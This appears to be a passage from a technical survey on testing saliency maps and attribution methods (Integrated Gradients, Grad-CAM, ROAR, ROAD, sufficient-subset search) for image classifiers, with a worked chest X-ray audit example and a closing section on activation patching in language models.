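Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly instead. Suppose a feature either has no effect or changes the score by at least 0.01 somewhere within a distance of 0.05, and the score never changes faster than the feature does. According to their formula, five runs at random values then have about a 92% chance of detecting an effect if there is one, and no chance of a false detection. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs.

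### Shifted class scores and leaked features

Many maps explain a logit, the class score before the softmax. The softmax formula is

p_c = e^{y_c} / Σ_j e^{y_j}

Adding the same amount to every class score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that the added amount can be any function of the input. A class score's gradient can therefore change in any way while the classifier's probabilities stay the same.

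Suppose a classifier's "dog" score is x1 and its "cat" score is 0. At the input (1, 1), it gives "dog" a probability of about 0.73. Adding 5·x2 to both scores leaves that probability the same, but the gradient of the "dog" score changes from (1, 0) to (1, 5). With a zero baseline, the Integrated Gradients scores change in the same way. The map now highlights x2, which has no effect on any probability.

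A replay can mislead in the same way. Keeping only x2 preserves 5 of the 6 points of the new "dog" score, but the probability of "dog" falls to 0.5, the same as for an empty input. Explaining the probability, or the difference between the "dog" and "cat" scores, fixes the problem in both cases.

The argument shows what could happen but doesn't establish how much it distorts the maps of ordinary trained networks. The paper also raises the question of why gradients look so structured in practice when nothing in the classification task requires it. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found no single best choice of output to explain. CAM-type methods did better with probabilities, methods that integrate gradients did better with the scores before the softmax, and results for plain gradients varied. Researchers should at least state which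 output a map explains.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) identifies another problem, which comes from the training data. Its BlockMNIST test images have a top block and a bottom block, and which one is informative varies from image to image. The gradients of networks with standard training often highlighted the uninformative block. The paper uses the term "feature leakage" for this effect, in which a gradient map can mark places that are informative in other images from the dataset, as well as those that are informative in the image it is meant to explain.

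This can happen in a linear model. Let t and b be the signals in the top and bottom blocks. The informative block has a signal of 1 or −1, and the other has a signal of 0. The model f = t + b always gives the right answer, and its gradient is always (1, 1). When the signal is in the bottom block, that block alone is enough, but the gradient is just as large for the top block. Multiplying the gradient by the input fixes this example because the empty block is zero. If that block contained a pattern and the baseline was black, the pattern could also receive a score.

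### Grading maps by necessity and sufficiency

These examples show that importance scores can mislead, but not how often they do in practice. Wang and colleagues graded seven kinds of map on necessity and sufficiency, using VGG-16 and 9,600 ImageNet photographs.

The model max(x1, x2) shows why both the deletion and restoration grades matter. Suppose x1, x2 and a third input, x3, are all 1, and x3 has no effect on the output. One map ranks the inputs x3, x2, x1, and another ranks them x1, x3, x2. Removing inputs in either order, by setting them to 0, gives scores of 1, 1 and 0, so a deletion test can't separate the two maps. Restoring them gives 0, 1, 1 for the first map and 1, 1, 1 for the second. The second map scores higher because it correctly starts with an input that is enough by itself.

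On the photographs, DeepLIFT ranked pixels relatively well for necessity and Grad-CAM did so for sufficiency, but no method was clearly best on both. Grad-CAM's result is consistent with its high areas under the insertion curve on ResNet-50, and it gives some support to using Grad-CAM heatmaps to find sufficient regions. However, the score evaluates only the order in which Grad-CAM ranks the pixels.

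Wang and colleagues also tested whether importance scores are proportional to the pixels' effect on the output. They argue that if two groups of pixels have the same total importance, removing either one should change the output by the same amount. Likewise, restoring either one to an empty image should have the same effect. They compared groups taken from the top of the ranking with groups taken from the bottom. Grad-CAM did poorly on the sufficiency version of the test, in which pixels are restored. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT ranked pixels better for necessity than gradient times input did, but their scores weren't clearly more proportional. The researchers suggest this is because completeness fixes only the total of all the scores.

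Scores of (½, ½) pass the proportionality test perfectly in both models, even though removing one feature leaves an output of 1 in the "either" model and 0 in the "both" model. This happens because the test only compares the two removals with each other, without checking whether half the importance accounts for half the output. Ancona and colleagues proposed a stricter requirement, called sensitivity-n, under which the scores of any n features must add up to the change caused by removing them. For n = 1, (½, ½) fails in both models.

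*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* reports newer tests that are more favorable to saliency maps. The first used 20 brain scans in which a network had detected bleeding, and the second used 100 photographs of faces that a network had correctly classified as smiling. The methods included Integrated Gradients and Guided Grad-CAM. The researchers rescaled each map from 0 to 1, kept only the pixels above a threshold, and measured how much the output changed.

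On the faces, many of the methods found sufficient sets over a wide range of thresholds. On the brain scans, many did so at thresholds below 0.1, but above that only the sets from the paper's own optimisation stayed sufficient. None of the existing methods found necessary sets in either test.

This is evidence that a thresholded map can pick out enough of an image. But the brain scans are a weak test, because the network gives a probability of about 0.64 to an average image with no scan in it, so a set of pixels has to account for less than 0.4 of the probability. Very low thresholds may also keep a lot of pixels. The paper describes the sets from thresholds below 0.1 as small, but the measure of size it cites seems to indicate that they are large.

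Sufficient sets were probably so much easier to find because the evidence was redundant. In scans with several areas of bleeding, the sufficient sets from the paper's optimisation covered one or two areas, while the necessary sets included at least part of every one. In the face images, the mouth was enough for a "smiling" prediction. But when the researchers hid the mouth and used a generative model to fill the gap, the new faces were still smiling, because the remaining features made a smile likely.

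### The reply that scores only divide the credit

Defenders of importance scores can accept all of these examples. In the "either" and "both" models, the target score rises by 1 and the two inputs play identical roles, so it is fair to give each input half the credit. Similarly, if two people each bring a key to a safe, they deserve equal credit whether the safe needs one key or two. The split isn't meant to show whether one key would have been enough. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is also correct about very small changes.

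Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey, who cite this result, argue that much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. They also distinguish dividing up a prediction among features from working out how it would change if someone altered a feature, and they call confusing the two a major source of misinterpretation.

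This defence of the methods is sound, but it doesn't cover how people use them. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the survival measure. That conclusion doesn't follow from the scores. Suppose a model has two features, and one of them raises the output by 0.5 when added to the baseline but lowers it by 0.5 when added to the other. Its Shapley value is exactly zero, although adding or removing it always changes the output.

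Trędowicz and colleagues think saliency maps are most useful when they identify regions that are enough to preserve the model's behaviour, and they don't expect gradients to do this. Anyone who defends Integrated Gradients as a way of dividing credit in effect concedes their point, because credit can be divided fairly whether each part is enough alone or no part is.

The scores can still help with a test of sufficiency. If a method satisfies completeness, adding the scores of a set of inputs to the model's output at the baseline predicts what the model would output for that set if inputs didn't interact. Running the model once with the other inputs masked gives the actual output. In the "either" model, the prediction for x1 is ½ and the result is 1, which indicates that the rest of the input repeats what x1 provides. In the "both" model, the result is 0, so x1 depends on something outside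 the set. The run determines whether x1 is enough against that baseline, and the scores help explain the result.

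## Is a partly hidden input a fair test?

Replay and subset search both depend on how a network responds to an image with parts hidden. If the "dog" score drops sharply when a black rectangle covers a dog's face, the face may have been the evidence, or the network may respond badly to black rectangles, which never appeared in its training data. Sundararajan and colleagues had this worry when they chose axioms over experiments.

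The objection combines three problems. The masked image may be so unlike the training data that the network's output means little. The pixels that replace the hidden region may also add information. For example, black pixels add evidence if one of the classes is a night scene, and the outline of the hidden region can reveal the shape of the object inside it. A search that tries thousands of masks may also find one that works only because of a quirk in the network. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse.

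### How black patches change the answer

Convolutional networks can misclassify an image even when the hidden parts hardly matter. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) covered 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs with black. In one example, a ResNet-50 stopped recognising a flatworm whether they hid the most salient patches, the least salient or a random selection. Its answers were "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". When they hid a random half of every image in a large sample, the predictions clustered in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

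The researchers call this effect missingness bias. Other fill colours gave similar results. Blur reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Blur also hides less than it seems to, because they could still roughly tell what a completely blurred photograph showed.

The bias can make a deletion test useless for comparing maps. Jain and colleagues used LIME, which hides random sets of patches and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. They ranked each image's patches by the ResNet's own LIME scores, by those of a second ResNet, by those of a different kind of network, and at random. Removing the top patches changed the ResNet's predictions about equally fast under all four rankings. Masks from Fong and Vedaldi's optimisation method also did no better than random ones.

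The unfamiliar look of a partly hidden image matters more when testing necessity than when testing sufficiency. Unfamiliar black patches usually push the network away from its original answer, so they can make an unimportant region look necessary. They can also make a sufficient set of pixels fail its test. If the score stays high with most of the image hidden, unfamiliarity is a less plausible explanation, unless black patches could suggest the label, as with "crossword puzzle", or a search chose the mask.

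### Retraining after removal

One remedy is to train a new network on masked images, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar to it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposes a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It uses the saliency method being tested to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the map found the useful pixels, the new network should be less accurate. The researchers trained five networks for each setting and compared the maps with a random ranking and an edge detector.

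A ResNet-50 was 76.68% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the first network was unfamiliar with the masked images, not because they contained too little information.

Hooker and colleagues conclude that a small subset of the inputs is enough for the decision. This is true of the retrained network but not of the original, which failed on nearly every masked image.

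On ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, saliency maps from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking and no better than the edge detector. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps from many noisy copies of an image, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the scores, and VarGrad takes their variance. The original SmoothGrad, which averages the scores without squaring them, did worse than random.

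### A different network can use different evidence

ROAR tests a retrained network, which may not rely on the same pixels as the network the map explains. Suppose x1 and x2 are always identical and the original model computes f = x1. A correct map gives x1 all the importance. If we remove x1 and retrain, the new model can use x2 and be just as accurate, so the correct map gets the worst possible ROAR result.

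Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the original. They argue that as more pixels are removed, accuracy will drop sharply once all the copies are gone. This helps detect redundancy, but a map still scores poorly for correctly leaving out a copy that the original network ignored.

Cai and colleagues find another reason for the poor results, which they call the sign issue. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with negative scores stay in the image until the end, even though they can be very informative. Suppose an image's fur raises the "terrier" score before the softmax by 1 and the "poodle" score by 2. If the two scores were equal without the fur, the probability of "terrier" falls from 0.50 to 0.27, and the fur gets a negative importance score for "terrier". A retrained network can still use that fur to recognize a dog.

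When Cai and colleagues ranked pixels by the absolute value of their Integrated Gradients scores, removing the top 90% lowered accuracy 6% further than random removal did. Hooker and colleagues had earlier found that squaring the scores, which gives the same ranking, made all three basic methods perform slightly better than random. The original result is therefore weak evidence that Integrated Gradients finds nothing useful.

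Cai and colleagues' test keeps the top-ranked pixels and retrains only the last layer, so it leaves most of the original network in place and can be 100 times faster than full retraining. But Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping pixels, with full retraining, and found that nearly all the methods scored about the same. Keeping a random 10% of the pixels already allows 63.53% accuracy, so a good map has little room to do better.

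### Information in the outline of a mask

Retraining also lets a network learn from the mask. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warns that the positions of the missing pixels give the retrained network extra cues. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the simple example of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so ROAR hides it, but the retrained network can still tell which side the object was on from the position of the mask.

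They measured this effect on CIFAR-10 by training a network to predict each photograph's class from its mask alone, without any pixel colours. The masks came from variants of Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. The network's accuracy reached almost 80% with some of these masks, compared with 85% for full images.

Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information with an equation. Write C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the image after replacement. I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, which measures how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other:

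I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, I(x′; C | M) is the information the image adds about the class once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. I(M; C) is the information the mask alone gives about the class, and I(M; C | x′) is what the mask would still add once the image is known. If every missing pixel has the same fixed colour, a network can easily read the mask from the image, so I(M; C | x′) is close to zero and offsets almost none of I(M; C).

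ROAD (RemOve And Debias) makes the missing pixels harder to spot. It fills each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal neighbour, and adds a little noise. Where missing pixels touch, it solves for their values together.

Rong and colleagues used this to rank eight saliency methods on CIFAR-10, removing either the most important or the least important pixels first. The table gives the rank correlations between different versions of the test, where 1 means two versions ranked the methods identically.

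| Versions compared | Fixed colour | Neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When hidden pixels are filled with averages of their neighbours, retraining the model hardly changes how the saliency methods rank, so ROAD skips retraining and takes less than 1% of the time that retraining would. This is an improvement, but agreement between the two tests doesn't prove that either is right. The comparison also covered only eight methods, all variants of Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation.

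Filling in from the neighbours also has a drawback: if a map marks scattered pixels, the replacement may put the evidence back, because adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 are so similar that an average of the neighbours often restores most of what a missing pixel showed. Cai and colleagues object that many maps make sense only relative to their own baseline, so testing them with a different replacement can be unfair.

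Blurry maps also score better on both ROAR and ROAD. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished maps without using the model or the data. This can't add any information about the model, yet it often improved the maps' ROAR scores. They traced the improvement to blurrier masks and found the same pattern with ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a consistent result on CIFAR-10. Accuracy after retraining didn't fall until 70% of the pixels marked by Integrated Gradients were removed, while Grad-CAM's smooth maps did well. Smoothing another method's maps made them perform as well as Grad-CAM's. The retrained network can recover scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a smooth map removes those neighbours too.

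### Networks that can handle missing parts

With a vision transformer, we can hide part of an image without putting anything in its place. The model turns each patch into a token and adds a code for its position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so we can drop the tokens for the hidden patches and process the rest.

Jain and colleagues tried this with a small vision transformer. As patches were removed, it kept its original prediction much longer than the ResNet did, and when its answer changed, the new one was usually related to the original, such as "sea slug" instead of "flatworm". The network's own LIME ranking now did better than the other three in the deletion test, which shows that the test could be used to distinguish a relevant map from an irrelevant one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples in which transformers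 classify images correctly after losing tokens, while a ResNet-50 gives plausible but wrong answers when the images are masked.

When testing a saliency map on a vision transformer by hiding parts of the input, dropping the tokens for those parts is worth considering. This method can hide only whole patches, and it doesn't help with convolutional networks. The remaining tokens also keep their position codes, so the outline of the hidden region may still be available to the network.

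Another option is to include masked inputs when training the network that people will use. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet with half the patches removed at random, which greatly reduced the bias and made the deletion test informative again. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) took a similar approach with text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They added a copy of every training example that kept the original label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across six datasets.

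Their argument for doing this is more careful than the usual complaint about unnatural inputs. They point out that for one fixed network, the score clearly changed because someone replaced part of the input, and that what the network would have done after different training is a question about another network. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data. Suppose someone trains a language model to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains its answers by replacing the word with a mask token. The training data never contained that token alone, so the model's output for it depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights, which then affect every explanation that uses this output.

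Training on masked copies encourages the network to respond sensibly to missing words. But when 95% of a review is gone, the remaining words may contain no evidence for the label, and training the network to predict it anyway may teach it to guess from weak cues. The method also can't help an auditor explain a network that is already in use.

Importance scores can still perform poorly even with better masked inputs. In the same study, Hase and colleagues gave each method, including Integrated Gradients and LIME, a similar compute budget. They found that only their own subset search consistently beat random search on sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

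### Integrated Gradients passes through unnatural inputs too

Integrated Gradients doesn't cover up parts of the photograph, but with a black baseline its path runs through very dark versions of it. Suppose that in all natural inputs, x1 and x2 are at least ½, and consider two models:

- A: f = x1 + x2
- B: f = x1 + x2 − ReLU(½ − x1) + ReLU(½ − x2)

The two models give the same output for every natural input, because both ReLU terms are zero there. They also agree at the baseline (0, 0), where the terms cancel. Yet at the input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives scores of (1, 1) for model A and (1.5, 0.5) for model B. B's scores differ because its slopes are 2 for x1 and 0 for x2 in the first half of the path, and 1 for both in the second half.

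Testing on natural inputs cannot show which set of scores is right, because the difference comes entirely from inputs that never occur. A replay has the same problem, since model A gives 1 and model B gives 1.5 when only x1 is kept. But a replay shows the model's output on an input that anyone can inspect, while the Integrated Gradients score combines the model's behaviour at many unnatural points.

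Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, cited by Jain and colleagues, found that Integrated Gradients maps can change significantly with the baseline's colour.

### Confident predictions from a few dozen pixels

Searches can produce masked images that look like noise to people but that a model classifies with very high confidence. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied their earlier search for sufficient input subsets to CIFAR-10 photographs. They replaced the hidden pixels with the average colour and required 99% confidence in the original label. For a ResNet20, the subsets averaged 2.4% of the image, or about 24 pixels.

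The researchers also hid all but 5% of the pixels in each test image, keeping the ones that survived longest in the search. A ResNet18 trained on ordinary photographs classified 94.8% of these images correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full images. Four people averaged 19.2% accuracy on a sample of such images, where guessing would give 10%.

They found similar behaviour on ImageNet with a faster search that uses gradients. An Inception v3 network needed an average of 9% of the image to reach 90% confidence. In an image of a pizza, the pixels it needed were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and in an image of a traffic light they were in the sky.

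Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. They believe the pixels are real shortcuts in the data, statistical patterns that predict the label without showing the object. The sky behind a traffic light could be one. A sceptic would reply that the search found arrangements of pixels that happen to trigger one network when the rest of the image is blank, and that the network doesn't use them to classify a complete photograph.

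To check that the result wasn't specific to one network, the researchers trained new networks on the selected pixels alone. Each row of the table lists the network that chose the pixels, and the last three columns give the new networks' accuracy on test images masked in the same way.

| Pixels chosen by | Its accuracy on full images | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
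| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Carter and colleagues take this as proof that the pixels contain valid signals for any network. But accuracy in the table depends mainly on which network selected the pixels and hardly at all on which one was trained on them. A ResNet20 is 92.5% accurate when trained on full photographs and 94.9% accurate when trained on only the 5% of pixels that a ResNet18 selected. Part of a photograph can't contain more information about the class than the whole, so the choice of pixels probably encodes the stronger ResNet18's prediction.

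The mask's outline could explain why the new networks do so well, since Rong and colleagues reached almost 80% accuracy from masks alone. This is a guess, because their masks came from other methods.

Random pixels are a better test because their positions can't reveal the class. Networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels were 50% to 54% accurate, about five times better than guessing. So a few dozen scattered pixels carry a lot of real information, though much less than the figures near 95% suggest.

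Other results are mixed. One trained ResNet18 classified the selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but another ResNet18 trained on the same full photographs scored only 25.8% on them. Carter and colleagues infer that different networks learn different patterns, but we would also expect this result if the search exploits quirks of a single network. The new networks had between 21% and 42% accuracy on full photographs, and Carter and colleagues acknowledge that these networks may not rely on the same features as the originals.

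The size of the sufficient sets is the best evidence that they are related to how a network classifies full photographs. Images that the network misclassifies have smaller sets than those it gets right, even though it is less confident about the misclassified images and would normally need more pixels to reach the threshold. This fits the idea that small, spurious patterns cause some of the errors, although the experiment didn't test whether the pixels in each set were responsible.

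Searches can include some protection against quirks. Trędowicz and colleagues randomly crop, shift, rotate and blur the composite image while optimising a mask. This is sensible, because a mask that works only when a few pixels are in exact positions should do badly under these changes. Even with this safeguard, a successful mask doesn't show that the network uses the selected region when the rest of the photograph is visible.

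### A sufficient set can be irrelevant to the full input

Passing a replay proves that a set is sufficient with the replacement used in the test. It doesn't prove that the network used only that set on the full input, or even that it used the set at all. Consider a model with three inputs:

f = c·a + (1 − c)·b

Here a is a dog's face, b is a patch of grass, and c is the rest of the scene. Each equals 1 in the photograph and 0 when hidden.

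| Inputs kept | Target score |
|---|---|
| a, b and c | 1 |
| b only | 1 |
| b and c | 0 |
| a and c | 1 |

Keeping only b preserves the full score, so b is a sufficient set with this baseline. But when c is 1, the formula reduces to f = a, and b has no effect. The grass affects the score only after someone hides the rest of the scene. A real network could behave like this if it processes mostly blank images differently from ordinary ones.

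Removing b from the full photograph leaves the score at 1, but that would also happen if b were genuine evidence that another part repeated. Restoring other parts around b is more informative, because the score falls to 0 when c returns without a, as in the earlier example where extra original pixels changed the answer from ladybug to newt. An auditor who finds a surprising sufficient set should therefore restore random portions of the rest and check whether the score stays high. A drop shows that the set can't support the answer in every context, although a score that stays high doesn't prove that the network relies on the set.

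### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Researchers could easily test whether the positions of the pixels selected by Carter and colleagues reveal the class. They could paint the selected pixels white and everything else black, then train a network on these images. If its accuracy came close to 95%, the earlier training results would mostly show that the positions reveal the class. If it stayed near 10%, the colours of the pixels would have to account for the networks' success.

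To find out whether the original networks rely on such sets, researchers need pictures in which they control the evidence. They could place each object on a randomly chosen background, so that nothing outside the object predicts the label in either the training or the test data. They could then train networks on these pictures and search for small sufficient sets. Any set that lies entirely in the background can't be a shortcut in the data. If many sets turned up there, researchers would have much less reason to trust searches on ordinary photographs.

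The researchers should repeat the search with networks also trained on randomly masked pictures. If the background sets disappeared, unfamiliar inputs probably caused them, and training with masks would be a good remedy. If the searches found sets only on the object from the start, the sceptics would have to explain why masking causes so much trouble on ordinary photographs but not on these pictures.

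## When a map will do and when replay or search is needed

Hiding parts of an input is an imperfect test and takes extra runs of the model. A map is enough for some purposes, so the choice of test depends on what someone wants to claim.

| Claim | What it takes to support it | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| "Look here first" | A map | One backward pass for Grad-CAM, 20 to 300 gradient calls for Integrated Gradients |
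| "The model responds to this region" | A replay that hides the region | One run |
| "This region alone is enough" | A replay that keeps only the region | One run for each replacement |
| "Here is a small region that is enough" | A subset search | About 160 runs for TRACE, 4,100 for greedy search over 64 regions |
| "This region is enough whatever the rest shows" | A proof | One verifier query, which may time out |
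| "The model doesn't use this region" | Removing the region alone and together with possible substitutes | One run for each combination |

A saliency map is good enough for deciding where to look first, because someone will inspect the highlighted region and a wrong suggestion wastes only a little time. The gradient can also show that the model responds to very small changes in a region. To test its response to larger changes, someone has to hide the region and run the model again.

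The hardest claim to support is that the model doesn't use a region. If hiding the region changes nothing, another region may have taken its place, as with the cat's two eyes. Adding the region to an empty image sometimes reveals this. In the earlier model (x1 and x2) or x3, with all inputs at 1, removing x1 leaves the output at 1 because of x3, and keeping only x1 gives 0 because x2 is missing. Both tests suggest that x1 is irrelevant, yet x1 decides the output when x2 is present and x3 is not. With 64 regions there are 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples to remove, so in practice auditors can test only the substitutes they think are likely.

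### Which tests are expensive?

Maps take little computation only in comparison with search and proof. Testing whether an already chosen region is enough takes one forward pass, while the Grad-CAM map that suggested the region took a forward pass and a backward pass. Integrated Gradients with 300 gradient calls, each of which needs both passes, takes more computation than TRACE's 160 runs.

Backward passes also need more memory because they require storing the network's intermediate results. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Gu and colleagues measured 7.2 GB for TRACE and 27.1 GB for LLaVA-CAM, which they could reduce to 16.0 GB with some engineering.

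The number of runs matters more when there are many images to explain. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) made Grad-CAM maps for all 303,768 decisions they studied from each of two classifiers. But they limited SHAP and LIME, which needed 1,000 altered copies of an image per explanation, to at most 500 X-rays from each of three sites.

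### Models that expose no gradients

When a company sells access to a model without revealing its weights, users can't apply Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients or formal proofs. They can still use occlusion, RISE, greedy search and TRACE, which need only the model's scores. Innani and colleagues recommend methods of this kind for commercial pathology systems, but warn that RISE can take thousands of runs per slide and that covering tissue with a solid colour creates a patch unlike any real tissue.

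If the model returns only a label, an auditor can still hide most of the image and check whether the label stays the same. Searching for the parts of the image that are enough to keep the label is harder, because the auditor can't tell from the label whether one failed set of parts was closer to working than another.

An auditor could also compute a map from a similar model with public weights. It can help the auditor choose a region to test, but networks of similar accuracy often have different sufficient sets, so the auditor still has to test that region on the commercial model.

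### An invented X-ray

The following case is invented. A classifier reports pneumonia when its score is at least 0.5, and it gives one chest X-ray a score of 0.93. The Grad-CAM map highlights the lungs. The X-ray also has a small marker in one corner that identifies the hospital. An auditor replaces different parts of the image with plain grey and gets these scores:

| What the classifier receives | Score for pneumonia |
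|---|---|
| Whole X-ray | 0.93 |
| Lungs only | 0.41 |
| Marker only | 0.90 |
| Everything except the lungs | 0.88 |
| Everything except the marker | 0.38 |

The score of 0.90 shows that the marker alone, on a grey background, is enough for the classifier to report pneumonia. The auditor should also run a completely grey image to check that the classifier doesn't report pneumonia by default.

The score of 0.38 shows that the classifier does not report pneumonia for this X-ray when grey replaces the marker. The marker therefore affects the score even when the rest of the image is present, unlike the patch of grass in the earlier example, which had an effect only when the rest was missing.

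The score is 0.41 when only the lungs are visible, so they are not enough on their own. They aren't necessary either, since the score is 0.88 with the lungs hidden. The classifier may still use them, though, because the marker could be making up for their absence. The auditor can test this by hiding both. If the score falls from 0.38 with only the marker hidden to 0.05 with both hidden, the lungs do provide evidence when the marker is missing. If it stays near 0.38, the auditor has no evidence that the classifier uses the lungs for this X-ray.

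The Grad-CAM map may be accurate. Grad-CAM shows where feature maps with positive weights are active, and the network may have such feature maps over the lungs. But a doctor who saw only the map would probably have approved the classifier. Four more runs were enough to show that the classifier depends on the marker.

These runs used one patient and one replacement. Before rejecting the classifier, the auditor should repeat them on more X-rays and fill the lung area with healthy lungs from another patient's X-ray. Pasting the marker onto X-rays of healthy people would show directly whether it causes false alarms.

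The auditor in this example already suspected the marker. Even without that suspicion, the two lung tests would have shown that the main evidence was elsewhere, and a search over the whole image could have found it.

### How well maps work on real chest X-rays

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) tested how well seven saliency methods locate disease on X-rays. According to *AutoSIGHT* (Dowling, Porubcin and Czajka, 2025), Grad-CAM did best, but all seven did poorly compared with human experts.

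Chapagai and colleagues found a similar gap with newer classifiers. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested both models at that hospital, at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For 520 findings in the Stanford X-rays, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the area radiologists had outlined for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the transformer. When other radiologists marked the most representative point, it lay inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

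The results depended heavily on the disease. For DenseNet-121, the map's brightest point was in the right place in 96.4% of cases of enlarged heart at the first hospital but only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening in Hanoi.

Grad-CAM did better in an earlier study, *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021), which tracked the eyes of five radiologists. On one measure, Grad-CAM maps matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as the radiologists matched one another. But a map would score lower on this test, as on the localisation tests, for correctly exposing the hospital marker.

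Chapagai and colleagues also examined whether a doctor could use a map to recognize a wrong prediction. Between 47% and 66% of the classifiers' positive findings were false alarms, depending on the classifier and site. For each finding, they divided the share of the map's importance that fell on the chest by the share of the image the chest occupied. If sensible-looking maps accompany correct predictions, this ratio should be higher for correct findings than for false alarms.

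For DenseNet-121, a randomly chosen correct finding had a higher map-based value than a randomly chosen false alarm 48.4% of the time at the first hospital and 61.8% of the time in Hanoi. Chance is 50%. The classifier's own confidence did better at both, with 64.6% and 68.5%. Adding the map to a confidence-based warning system made almost no difference at the first hospital and made the system worse in Hanoi.

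In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's positive findings were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half whose maps showed the most importance on the chest reduced it to 50.3%. At the first hospital, selecting by the map gave a slightly higher share of false alarms than keeping every finding.

Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the disease, and this evidence is usually in the chest whether or not the patient is ill. The maps passed the randomisation test but still failed to identify mistakes. However, the researchers summarised each map with a single number and didn't test how radiologists would use the maps. They also didn't hide parts of the X-rays, so the study doesn't show which parts were enough for the predictions.

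This is strong evidence against treating a plausible map as a sign that a diagnosis is correct. To judge whether a diagnosis is correct, a hospital would do better to measure the classifier's accuracy on the hospital's own patients and use the classifier's confidence scores. Innani and colleagues report that a panel of 37 experts on AI-based cancer biomarkers took a similar view, treating accuracy and the ability to work on new patients as essential but explanations only as recommended.

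### Swapping activations inside a language model

Researchers who study language models face the same choice between a quick estimate and a real test when they want to know which internal components produce an answer. These components include neurons and attention heads, which move information between words. The numbers these components output are called activations.

*Activation patching* replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". To test one component:

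1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save the component's activation.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite that component's activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

The second prompt serves as the baseline. Patching finds only the components that handle the difference between the two landmarks. It won't find those that recognise English or determine that the answer should be a place, because both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location.

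If "Rome" is the answer to explain, the Colosseum prompt is the *clean* prompt and the Louvre prompt is the *corrupted* one. Researchers can patch in either direction:

- **Noising** puts a corrupted activation into the clean run. If "Rome" disappears, the component was necessary.
- **Denoising** puts a clean activation into the corrupted run. If "Rome" returns, the component was sufficient.

Noising and denoising can give different results, as in the "both" and "either" models. Noising one component at a time finds both components if the model needs them together, while denoising one at a time finds both if either one is enough.

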